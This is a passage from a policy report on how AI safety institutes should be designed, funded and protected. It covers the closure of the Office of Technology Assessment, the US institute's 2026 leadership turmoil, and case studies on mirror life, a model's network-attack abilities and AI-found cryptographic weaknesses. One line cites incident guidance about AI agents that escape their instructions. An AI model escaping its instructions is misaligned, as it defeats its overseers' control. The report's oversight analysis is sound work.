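All the figures are invented, but the comparison shows that supporters and opponents of a merger should be arguing about how much the existing agencies differ in their information and habits. It is better to keep the agencies and fill the gaps if they do differ, but a single agency does better if they read the same reports and consult the same experts, because their overlap is then mostly wasted effort. The complaint that inspectors all ask the same questions suggests that the overlap in laboratory inspections is largely wasted.

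The calculation is mainly a reason for an AI safety institute not to become the merged agency. Its staff would have to take over laboratory inspections and animal welfare as well as keep up with AI, which is a much bigger job than filling gaps.

### How AI institutes borrow expertise

The US institute already uses other agencies' specialists through TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a task force it announced in November 2024 and chairs. The first members came from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from NIH, and included the National Security Agency and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

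Members contribute specialists and equipment, and together they develop tests, assess risks and simulate attacks. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and critical infrastructure. This gives the institute much of the knowledge that a harm-based remit would need, without making it responsible for every technology that could cause those harms.

The British institute has a similar arrangement with the Home Office and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists at Porton Down study chemical and biological weapons. In both countries, the outside experts help to test AI. Neither arrangement makes anyone responsible for examining dangerous laboratory methods that do not involve AI, although the experts already involved are qualified to do so.

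The US screening policy of November 2026 goes a little further. It directs NIST to develop standards and tests for companies that sell synthetic DNA and for the machines that make it. A public body would therefore write the tests for the desktop DNA printer in the earlier examples, at least for printers that federally funded laboratories buy. NIST can do this work without widening the AI institute's remit, and staff in different parts of the agency can ask each other for help.

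### Deciding who does what

A government that shares the work has to decide who leads on each technology. The institute should usually lead on AI models, because it has the agreements with developers and knows how to draw out a model's abilities. Biologists should design the task and say how much extra risk would matter. A biological agency should lead on laboratory methods that don't involve AI, and the institute can help to design the trial and analyse the results.

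The lead body may also need to change. NIH led on gene therapy while it was new, and the FDA took over once trials had become fairly routine. That handover came seven years after the first approved trial, by which time the growing number of similar applications had strained the system. Ministers could avoid some of this strain by setting a date, perhaps two years after work begins, for deciding whether a regulator should take over.

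An institute may not be allowed to know the correct answers to questions about nuclear weapons because they are secret. A national laboratory can then write the questions, run the test on a secure computer and mark the answers, while the institute supplies the model and checks the method. Developers' secrets need similar care, since a company that shares an unreleased model with one agency may not want ten others to have it.

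The Gelsinger case shows the danger of being too cautious about sharing information. The agencies should agree beforehand which findings must go to everyone with power to act, and how quickly. They can share these findings without passing on the model or the secret questions. A short warning that a system can help with a particular step towards a weapon would often be enough.

Agencies will sometimes disagree about what a finding means. Testers might report that an AI agent triples novices' success at a laboratory task, while biologists reply that the task is too easy to matter. The US institute chairs TRAINS but has no authority over the Defense or Energy Department, so it cannot settle such a dispute. Both sides should put their reasons in writing, and a named official above them should decide by a fixed date. This could be a Cabinet Office minister in Britain, and would probably have to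 be someone in the White House in the United States. The Federation says the White House currently has no single agency it can ask to lead on a new biological threat.

For technologies that fall outside every existing body's remit, an AI safety institute could adapt a rule that the Institute of Medicine proposed for RAC in 2014. RAC would review a trial only if other bodies could not do so adequately and the trial involved something new, such as a method not yet tried on people or a little-known risk. The director of NIH could add other cases that raised serious social or ethical concerns.

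An institute could apply the same two conditions to technologies. It would take a first look at something new and potentially catastrophic if no specialist body could examine it properly, and hand it over as soon as one could. To avoid NExTRAC's problems, the institute's staff would need their own small budget, such as the £1 million a year suggested earlier, and the right to choose some subjects without a request. They should also have to complete a set number of first looks each year, so that ministers would notice if the work stopped. If the company with the cheap way to build viruses agreed, someone who understood its method would then at least visit it.

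## Keeping the institution funded, independent and in existence

That visit can happen only if the institute still exists and its staff are free to report what they find. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 even though it had a founding law, a cross-party board and many admirers. The US institute has none of the Office's formal protections, and in 2026 it lost two directors within about three months.

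### How Congress closed the Office

Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. By March 1995 Senator Connie Mack, whose subcommittee handled that spending, planned to end funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. The American Institute of Physics's *On the Edge* (1995) put the Office's budget at $21.97 million and its staff at 190. Congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a $2.4 billion budget, so closing the Office would provide about a ninth of the saving.

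Their main public argument was duplication. Ron Packard, Mack's counterpart in the House, said he had found "serious duplication" because the Congressional Research Service and GAO also employed people who understood science. Jim Sasser, a Democratic senator, had already passed on similar complaints from colleagues in 1979.

The evidence of duplication was weak. The Senate committee that wanted to close the Office also opposed moving its work to the Congressional Research Service because the two bodies' purposes and methods were "quite different", which suggests they weren't doing the same job. Some overlap was useful. GAO had already found problems in a billion-dollar plan for new Social Security computers when Congress asked the Office for a second opinion. According to The New Atlantis, the options in the Office's 1994 report helped Congress save several hundred million dollars. That was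 probably more than the Office cost in a decade.

Republicans rarely made the charge of bias in public, but according to The New Atlantis, many still resented the reports on missile defence and remembered Edward Kennedy's influence in the 1970s. This resentment was not universal. Orrin Hatch, who had asked for an ethics review of the Office in 1984, co-sponsored an attempt to save it in 1995.

The House came close to saving the Office's work. In June, Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, proposed moving it into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million a year, a cut of about a third. The House voted 228 to 201 to adopt his plan as a change to a Democrat's amendment, then rejected the amended version 214 to 213. Democrats complained that the Republican leadership had ignored two members who were trying to vote. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First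 Vote* (1995), the leaders agreed to set the result aside, and the House then approved the $15 million by 220 to 204. The amendment failed only in the 214 to 213 vote, although the Congressional Research Service says in its history of the Office that the House did not pass it.

The Senate rejected a similar $15 million plan, which Hatch co-sponsored, by 54 votes to 45 (AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995)). Five senators changing sides would have reversed the result. A week later, negotiators from the two chambers agreed to close the Office, accepting the view of Harry Reid, a Democrat, that it was "a luxury" (COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995)).

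The House's plan to save the Office would have taken the $15 million from another congressional agency, the Library of Congress, which includes the Congressional Research Service. The negotiators restored the Library's money and provided $3,615,000 for "an orderly shutdown" of the Office, according to the Congressional Record. The Office closed on 29 September 1995.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so on paper the Office still exists. It has had no money since February 1996.

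### Three decades of attempted revival

Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman, led the early efforts to bring the Office back. In later attempts, supporters asked for much less than the $22 million the Office once received.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Bill to restore the Office's funding | 87 co-sponsors, almost all Democrats, but it did not become law |
| 2004 | $30 million for a similar centre within GAO | House rejected it, 252 to 115 |
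| 2017 | Amendment to reopen the Office | House rejected it, 236 to 191 |
| 2018 | Amendment to reopen it with $2.5 million | House rejected it, 217 to 195 |
| 2019 | $6 million to reopen it | House approved it, but the final budget left it out |

AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) reports the 2004 result, and Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reports those for 2017 and 2018. Members voted largely along party lines in 2018, and the House approved the money a year later, after Democrats took control of the chamber. Congress has still not reopened the Office.

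This pattern is a problem even for people who want the Office back. Congress designed it to serve both parties, but the push to reopen it now comes mostly from Democrats, so the next Republican majority might close it again. Michael McCord, who worked on a 2019 review of Congress's scientific advice, told members that the serious question was whether there was enough support to "go that route and sustain it". The growth of GAO's technology unit has also made a separate office look less necessary.

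If a defunded agency has few opponents, leaving its founding law in place can help it reopen. In 1995, Congress stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that recommends better procedures to other agencies. Congress restored its funding in 2009, and it reopened the following year under the same law.

### Whether a wide remit left the Office without defenders

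In early 1995 Congressional Quarterly wrote that the Office of Technology Assessment had "no large, protective constituency, so it's an easy kill". One explanation is that the Office studied subjects as different as contact lenses and missiles, so it was not essential to anyone. If that is right, widening an AI safety institute's remit could make it easier to close.

The survival of the Congressional Research Service suggests that an agency can cover many subjects and keep Congress's support. It covered at least as many as the Office of Technology Assessment did. Any member can put questions to its staff, who answer about half a million a year. The Office worked mainly for committee chairs, and according to The New Atlantis, the many members who arrived in 1995 barely knew it existed. The Office lacked a large group of regular users, which it could have had without giving up any subjects.

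A narrow remit did not reliably protect other bodies either. The Administrative Conference had one subject, and Congress closed it in the same autumn. The Bureau of Mines had the support of a whole industry and shut a few months later. In 2025 the Energy Department replaced six advisory committees, each covering a different field of science, with a single committee for all six fields.

Peter Blair, the Office's former assistant director, gives four reasons for its closure in *Closing OTA* (Blair, 2013). The Office had no fixed role in an established congressional process. It had few supporters among ordinary members. It competed with its sister agencies for a shrinking budget. Closing it also let politicians say they had abolished an entire agency while cutting less than 1 per cent of the legislative budget. The shrinking budget and the appeal of abolishing an agency explain why Congress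 wanted to close one in 1995, and it chose the Office because the Office had no fixed role and few supporters.

Neutrality is a less convincing explanation for the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The encyclopedia entry *Office of Technology Assessment* attributes the closure to it, on the grounds that OTA was hard to defend because it did not campaign for policies. But the Congressional Budget Office also avoids recommending policies, and it survived, probably because members of Congress need its cost estimates for their bills. Slowness was a real weakness, but OTA's last director was already cutting management and trying to produce reports faster.

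Breadth may still have harmed the Office indirectly, because it is easier to give a specialised body a routine task that people would miss. An AI safety institute already has such a task in testing new models, and would keep it if it also took a few first looks at other technologies. A separate body that did only first looks would be in a position much more like the Office's.

### What happened to the US institute in 2026

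The Commerce Department hired a director for the institute in April and dismissed him within days, according to the Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary, and the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In early November, the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, was still running both NIST and the institute.

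Control had meanwhile been moving towards the White House. Reuters reported, citing The Information, that around April the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the institute. The October plan to move three of the institute's senior officials would have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, the Associated Press described the arrangement as informal.

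It is harder to establish what happened to the institute's publications. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of that month Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the institute resume publishing "to the extent possible" (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The Associated Press wrote in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

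Taken literally, that is wrong. At least six publications by the institute or its partners have appeared since June:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | A Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK institute | A Chinese model's hacking ability |
| After 14 August | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | A Chinese model |
| October | Ten practices for handling incidents, with two security agencies | Guidance for developers |
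| 28 October | DualChem, published by the company Scale AI in partnership with the institute | A test of risks from AI in chemistry |
| 24 November | Draft advice on uplift studies | Guidance for evaluators |

The three assessments all concern Chinese models, and American ones appear only for comparison. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) names two American models and rates GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to one of them, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives one important result for American models as an average for an unnamed group, so readers can see how far ahead these models were but not which one was most dangerous. The best of them completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while Kimi K3 completed 17.

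NIST's list of the institute's publications contains no similar assessment of a new American model in 2025 or 2026, although the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The June order therefore cannot be the main reason the public knows so little about those evaluations. The list contains only guidance after the GLM-5.3 assessment, so the Associated Press may have been right that evaluation reports had stopped by November. Outsiders can say only that reports on Chinese models continued for some weeks after the reported order and that guidance has continued throughout.

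Other agencies now control some of the information. According to Budd's letter, the presidential order of June 2026 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. In September the administration settled a lawsuit by agreeing to give a campaign group documents about its voluntary testing framework, but then withheld the main ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

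*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) recommends, as its tenth practice, that companies whose AI agents escape their instructions "share information publicly".

### Independence or influence

Critics of the new reporting line worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. A White House official defended the change, saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the institute's leaders closer to the people deciding AI policy. Others told the Associated Press that the institute might gain prominence and money.

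Both sides have a point, partly because the institute was never independent. Lutnick, whom the president can fire at any time, could already overrule its director. If its findings now reach the people who decide whether to delay a model, the institute may have more effect than it did when it published reports that nobody had to respond to.

So far, though, there is more evidence of lost independence than of greater influence. The institute has gone months without a permanent director, and the June order gave the classified tests to other agencies. Its yearly allocation was still $10 million in November. A larger budget or a delayed release would help supporters of the change answer the critics, and a published report criticising an American company's newest model would help even more.

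### What the two institutes have to spend

Published funding figures for the US institute range from $10 million to $84 million because they measure different things. The $10 million is its yearly allocation, which matches the upper limit Congress set for it in NIST's 2024 budget. IFP's figure of about $15 million adds a temporary government loan. IFP's totals of $26 million and $84 million are proposals. None of these figures seems to include the specialists and equipment that other agencies lend through the TRAINS task force, so the institute can do more than its budget alone would allow, as long as those agencies are willing to keep lending them.

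Even so, Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment about three times as much, in 2019 prices, in the office's last full year, and still considered it small enough to close without much trouble.

The UK institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The funding is about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which fits the Associated Press's estimate that the American institute gets roughly an eighth as much. When the British government founded its institute, it promised to keep yearly funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

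That promise is not law. The UK institute is part of a government department and has no founding statute, so ministers could close it without asking Parliament. They did this to a respected adviser in 2010, when they decided to abolish the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing body with a wide remit that had existed for 40 years. They said they now had other sources of expert advice. Packard had made much the same argument against the Office.

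### Protecting an institute from closure

A founding law would stop a minister or president from abolishing an institute with an announcement. In 2019 Donald Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third of their advisory committees, but exempted those that a statute required. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacking incidents, existed only because of a presidential order. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members while they were studying a Chinese attack on American telephone companies. The government also ended 75 health committees that year, including NExTRAC.

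A law takes time to pass, however, and can fix a definition that later becomes too narrow. It also does not oblige anyone to use the body. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has a statute but has not met recently, and the Office's statute still exists 31 years after the Office closed.

Legislators can partly solve the money problem by committing funds for several years. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that any given budget vote will close an institute. Over 20 yearly votes, its chance of survival is

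0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

If legislators voted only every three years, there would be about seven votes, and the institution's chance of survival would rise to 0.95^7, or about 70 per cent. That estimate is too optimistic, because determined opponents can wait for the next vote or reopen an earlier one. But less frequent votes would help protect the institution from a brief enthusiasm for cuts like the one in 1995.

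Commitments to fund institutions years in advance have a mixed record in the United States. In 2010 Congress gave the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, which pays for studies comparing medical treatments, a dedicated fund for ten years. The institute survived repeated attempts to repeal the health law that created it, and Congress renewed the fund in 2019. Congress also used to approve money for public broadcasting two years ahead to protect it from political pressure, but in July 2025 a new majority took back $1.1 billion that had already been approved. Within weeks, the Corporation for Public Broadcasting announced that it would close.

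Long funding commitments also make it harder to move money away from a body that has stopped being useful. Britain's spending reviews, which set departments' budgets for several years, are a reasonable compromise. But a department can still cut one of its own units during that time.

Moving the institute outside government and giving it an endowment would protect it from most of these threats. If it spent 4 per cent of the endowment each year, it would need $250 million to replace the American institute's yearly allocation, or about £1.65 billion to match British spending. The smaller sum might be affordable. But outside government, the institute would find it harder to get secret information or borrow government scientists, and companies might have less reason to cooperate with it.

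An endowment can help a public body survive outside government. Nesta, a British innovation body, began in 1998 with £250 million of lottery money. When ministers were closing public bodies in 2010, they decided to turn Nesta into an independent charity, which its endowment made possible. Denmark's Board of Technology has also survived as a foundation, but it lost its official role in parliament.

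The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. It objects that safety claims still rest on tests by developers or by outside firms that the developers choose. A clearinghouse could reduce that conflict of interest, but it could not replace government testers who have access to weapons secrets.

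### Protecting what the staff find

Politicians can suppress an institute's findings without closing it. The usual safeguard against political control is a board with members from more than one party. The Office's board helped keep it credible for two decades, and Houghton's defence of the Office in 1995 shows that such a board can win an institute allies. But a board like this can also cause delay and may deadlock.

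A board's members also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes. That left one member, too few for the board to conduct official business. It is harder for a president to remove the members of a board that answers to a legislature, but ministers have little reason to accept such a board.

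Fixed terms have a similar weakness. They let a director publish an unwelcome result without fear of being fired, but only if the law also limits dismissal. The FBI's director has a ten-year term, yet Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. The head of GAO serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. That protection has held, although it could also leave Congress with a poor head of the agency for a long time. The Office's directors had terms of up to six years, which their board could end early.

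A five-year term for the leaders of an AI safety institute would probably outlast one government. Dismissing them could require the approval of a panel of legislators, as dismissing the leaders of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent economic forecasts, requires the approval of a committee of MPs.

That office also has a duty to publish at least two forecasts a year, and its history shows that legislators need to word such duties carefully. In September 2022 the government announced large tax cuts without asking for a new forecast, and investors sold British government debt in alarm. The duty did not help, because ministers controlled the timing of forecasts. In 2024 Parliament changed the law to allow the office to publish an assessment on its own initiative if ministers announce large measures without requesting one.

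An AI institute could publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with the dangerous details in a secret annex. It could not publish everything, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous, and developers would share less if rivals could read about their unreleased products. Where even a summary would reveal too much, the institute could publish the number of evaluations completed and the reason for withholding each summary. If the US institute had a duty to publish this information, outsiders would not have to infer from a web page what had stopped in 2026.

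A duty to publish is probably the most cost-effective of these protections. It costs almost nothing, requires no new agency, and makes interference easier to notice. But it would not have saved the Office, which published regularly until it closed, so an institute also needs funding that a single vote cannot easily remove.

### Bills in Congress and plans in Britain

The US institute has no founding law of its own. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills that would have given it one, but neither became law.

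*The strongest AI bills yet*, which Transformer published in December 2026, describes three plans for a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

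Congress would have to decide whether the new regulator should absorb the existing institute or work beside it. Absorbing it would give the institute's testers a legal basis and the power to act on what they find, but it would also make developers more guarded with them. Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would not by itself protect its staff from a commerce secretary or a president. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a larger body, a Department of Artificial Intelligence, in a bill that would ban superintelligent AI.

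All these proposals concern AI, and none would create a body to examine dangerous technologies in general. An initial assessment of a new way of making viruses, for example, would still need separate permission.

Britain has no comparable government bill. A parliamentary committee called for AI legislation in September 2026, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that countries should agree on international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He plans to seek that agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so a law to secure the UK institute's position could take some time. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could agree publication rules and a fixed term for the institute's director without waiting for Parliament.

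## Judging a design against three real cases

Ministers can test an institution's design before they rely on it by applying it to past events that surprised existing bodies. For each event, a reviewer first establishes who gave the earliest warning, which public body had the remit, when the first public assessment appeared, what power anyone had to act, and which problems nobody dealt with. The reviewer then uses the proposed institution's remit, staff list and legal powers to work out what it could have done on each date with the information people had then.

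That last condition is hard to meet because we now know which warnings mattered. An official who read the first warning about mirror life in 1992 would have seen it among hundreds of other worries. A fair test therefore includes some alarms that came to nothing, and cases that the design's supporters did not pick. Two of the three cases below involve AI, which favours bodies that study AI. All three also became urgent within two years, so they offer little evidence of how an institution would cope with a quiet decade.

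### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Known life makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite form throughout.

Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and break the germs down with enzymes that fit those shapes. The viruses that kill bacteria also depend on these shapes. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the reverse shapes, so if one escaped from a laboratory, it might meet little resistance in people, animals, plants or soil. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium yet, but scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (RAND, 2026).

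The first warning about mirror organisms came in 1992. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* recounts that scientists wrote in *Science* that these organisms would have "built-in immunity to attack from normal life", and that people should think about this before trying to make them. Yet in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to researchers who planned to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

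Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) gave a much fuller warning in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* on 12 December 2024 (Scientific American, *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without strong new evidence that the danger was not extraordinary, and published a long technical report alongside the article. Kate Adamala had worked towards a mirror cell, so she was arguing against her own line of research.

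Some chemists were less worried. David Perrin of the University of British Columbia thought the article gave readers an inflated view of the danger, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). He wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond, what a microbe needs to cause disease, and how many existing drugs might help. He found the technical report more reasonable, so part of his complaint was about presentation. Still, a minister choosing between Perrin's view and Adamala's would have wanted an assessment by people who had not already taken a side.

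The UK Government Office for Science held an expert roundtable in January 2025 and published a summary, *Mirror life* (2025), on 12 June, six months after the *Science* article. The participants distinguished single mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs and materials, from mirror cells that can copy themselves. Banning everything called "mirror life" would also stop work on the molecules. The summary gives the participants' views and is not government policy.

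In the United States, the obvious body to ask was NExTRAC, NIH's committee for emerging biotechnology, but NIH had given it other work. On 29 September 2025, the day of NExTRAC's last meeting, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, held a workshop on mirror biology. Smith (2025) reviewed the earlier warnings there in *Opening remarks*. Speakers thought that natural barriers might slow progress towards a self-copying mirror organism, and that experts needed a research agenda to narrow their disagreements about the risk.

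Universities and scientists organised much of the other follow-up, including meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes another meeting in Washington in October 2025, with panels on biosafety and lessons from past scientific controversies. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, but the committee can only advise.

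In July 2026, 19 months after the *Science* article, the US policy on dangerous research named mirror organisms in a footnote. That ended federal funding for work on them but left private and foreign laboratories free to continue. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans mirror organisms as weapons, but a laboratory that built one out of curiosity would probably not violate the convention.

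Some existing safeguards also check for the wrong thing. Companies that screen DNA orders compare them with sequences from known dangerous germs. A mirror copy of a harmless gut bacterium would have a harmless sequence, and its danger would come from the handedness of its molecules. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, finds a similar problem with synthetic cells in general, which range from mixtures that cannot reproduce to entities with a genome. Rules written for particular organisms or sequences fit them badly, and so do the boundaries between agencies. Somebody still has to decide where mirror-life research should stop between a single molecule and a living cell.

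### Claude Mythos

Governments had already built institutions for the second case. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it to a limited group of organisations so they could repair their systems first. Six days later, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own test results. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

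By IFP's count, the US government had more than a year's warning of this ability, and cyber defence agencies had a clear remit.

Officials still had to improvise, hurriedly convening the task force and bankers' meeting described earlier. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, went weeks without access to the model. Anthropic had decided which defenders would get it first, and no law specified whom the company had to include.

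IFP blames a shortage of staff and money, but that explains slow testing better than it explains the missing access, which CISA and the developers could have agreed on months earlier. CISA did get a formal role in testing models' hacking abilities under the presidential order of June 2026, about two months after the announcement.

The government had those two months only because Anthropic chose to hold the model back. If the first model with this ability had come from a developer that published its weights, attackers could have had it the same day as defenders. A reviewer should therefore grade the testing and the response separately. Testing took less than a week in Britain, but the agency in Washington with the most infrastructure to protect was still waiting.

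### The December 2026 cryptography findings

Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a given number. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government. They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the dates of the discoveries secret.

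The statement ended a confusing week:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic published a theoretical attack on two new encryption standards |
| Wednesday 2 December | The NSA urged a faster move to the new standards, citing private disclosures by AI companies |
| Thursday 3 December | British officials confirmed that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery |
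| Saturday 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI gave their explanation |

The new standards are "post-quantum", meaning they should resist quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic said its published attack posed no practical danger but left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. On Wednesday the NSA urged people to move quickly to standards that Anthropic had just cast some doubt on, without explaining that its own warning was about something else. NIST (2026) said the next day that it had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in the new standards.

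Other messages that week were inconsistent. The NSA advisory called on operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the change (reproduced in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Yet the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said jointly that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume the problem affected anything using the two most common families of public-key encryption. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

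*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and that a US official felt the need to say people did not have to hoard food. Rumours had also spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with an easily checked answer is also easy to solve. No solution followed that week, so the rumour is a useful false alarm for the test. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of detail for much of the speculation.

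The official messages were in fact compatible, as a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca makes clear. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the years it will take to replace the encryption, and z the years until somebody can break it. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

A hospital that must keep records secret for ten years and needs four years to replace its encryption has a problem if an attack becomes practical within 14 years, even if nobody can carry one out today. Spies are already storing encrypted messages to read later, according to the NSA. Even without anybody building a quantum computer, new mathematics shortens the time until an attack becomes practical, so officials could sensibly tell people to stay calm but replace their encryption quickly.

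In this case, unlike the other two, a remedy already existed. An order earlier in 2026 had moved the federal deadline for changing to post-quantum encryption from 2035 to 2030, and *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had set out NIST's plan in October. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the new encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Governments had prepared for quantum computers, and much the same preparation works against weaknesses that AI found.

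It was partly lucky that the new standards rest on different mathematics from the weakened systems. If the companies' secret discovery had broken the new standards, organisations would have been hurrying to adopt broken encryption. A more general protection is to know where each system uses encryption and to make that encryption easy to replace, whichever algorithm fails next. The NSA asked for much of this in its advisory.

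Officials' powers varied. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, but most private companies face no such rule. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Whitehouse says Britain's deadlines "aren't optional", although his agency gives guidance and cannot fine anyone. The agency had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels. Governments without such access presumably had to rely on the public statements.

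### The three records side by side

| | Mirror life | Claude Mythos | Cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Letter in *Science* in 1992, then the detailed article of December 2024 | More than a year beforehand, by IFP's count | Private reports from the two companies, on undisclosed dates |
| Public body with the remit | No clear owner, though NIH could have asked NExTRAC | AI institutes for testing, cyber agencies for defence | NSA, NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre |
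| First public assessment | British roundtable summary, 12 June 2025 | British test results, 13 April 2026 | British confirmation that the discovery was valid, 3 December 2026, without technical details |
| Power to act | In the US, control of federal funding | Mainly voluntary agreements in the first weeks | Binding deadlines for US government systems, mostly advice for others |
| What went unhandled | Private and foreign laboratories, and the line between molecules and cells | CISA's early access and a prepared plan for banks | A clear public explanation, old equipment that cannot take updates, and messages that spies have already stored |

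Of the three cases, only mirror life had no institution that was obviously responsible for it. In the other two, competent bodies had the remit but still had trouble getting access or explaining themselves, and a wider remit would not have fixed that.

### How three kinds of remit would have done

The second column of the next table contains facts, and the other columns contain judgements about imaginary bodies with a reasonable budget and no regulatory powers.

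| Case | Fact to start from | AI-only body | Harm-based body | Body for any frontier technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror life | The danger does not depend on AI | Would probably have ignored it | Would have covered it only if the remit included accidents as well as weapons | Best placed to start early |
| Claude Mythos | An AI-only institute published results in six days | Would have tested it well | A cyber body could have linked the tests to repairs, if it had AI testers | Would have needed the same testers, and might have had fewer |
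| Cryptography findings | AI companies found the weaknesses, and cryptography agencies had the remedy | Could have tracked the ability but not replaced the encryption | A cyber body would have been best placed | Would have added little |

The judgements about harm-based bodies depend heavily on how the remit is worded. A remit for "mass-casualty weapons" would leave out a scientist who built a mirror bacterium with good intentions and lost control of it. A remit for "mass casualties from any new technology" would include that scientist but leave out broken encryption, which might ruin banks without killing anybody. One body could cover all three cases only if ministers gave it a list of harms, which would need updating just as a list of pathogens does.

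The National Cyber Security Centre's record in the third case is evidence for a harm-based body. Within a day of the NSA's advisory, the Centre had explained that there were two separate discoveries, and it kept its existing timetable. But it did not find the weaknesses itself, and its officials could explain them only because the Americans had shared them.

The evidence on wide remits is mixed. Britain's Government Office for Science can look at any technology, and it had experts discussing mirror life within seven weeks of the *Science* article. It could choose its subjects, while NExTRAC, whose remit was also wide enough, had to wait for NIH to ask. For early assessment, control of the agenda probably mattered more than a wide remit.

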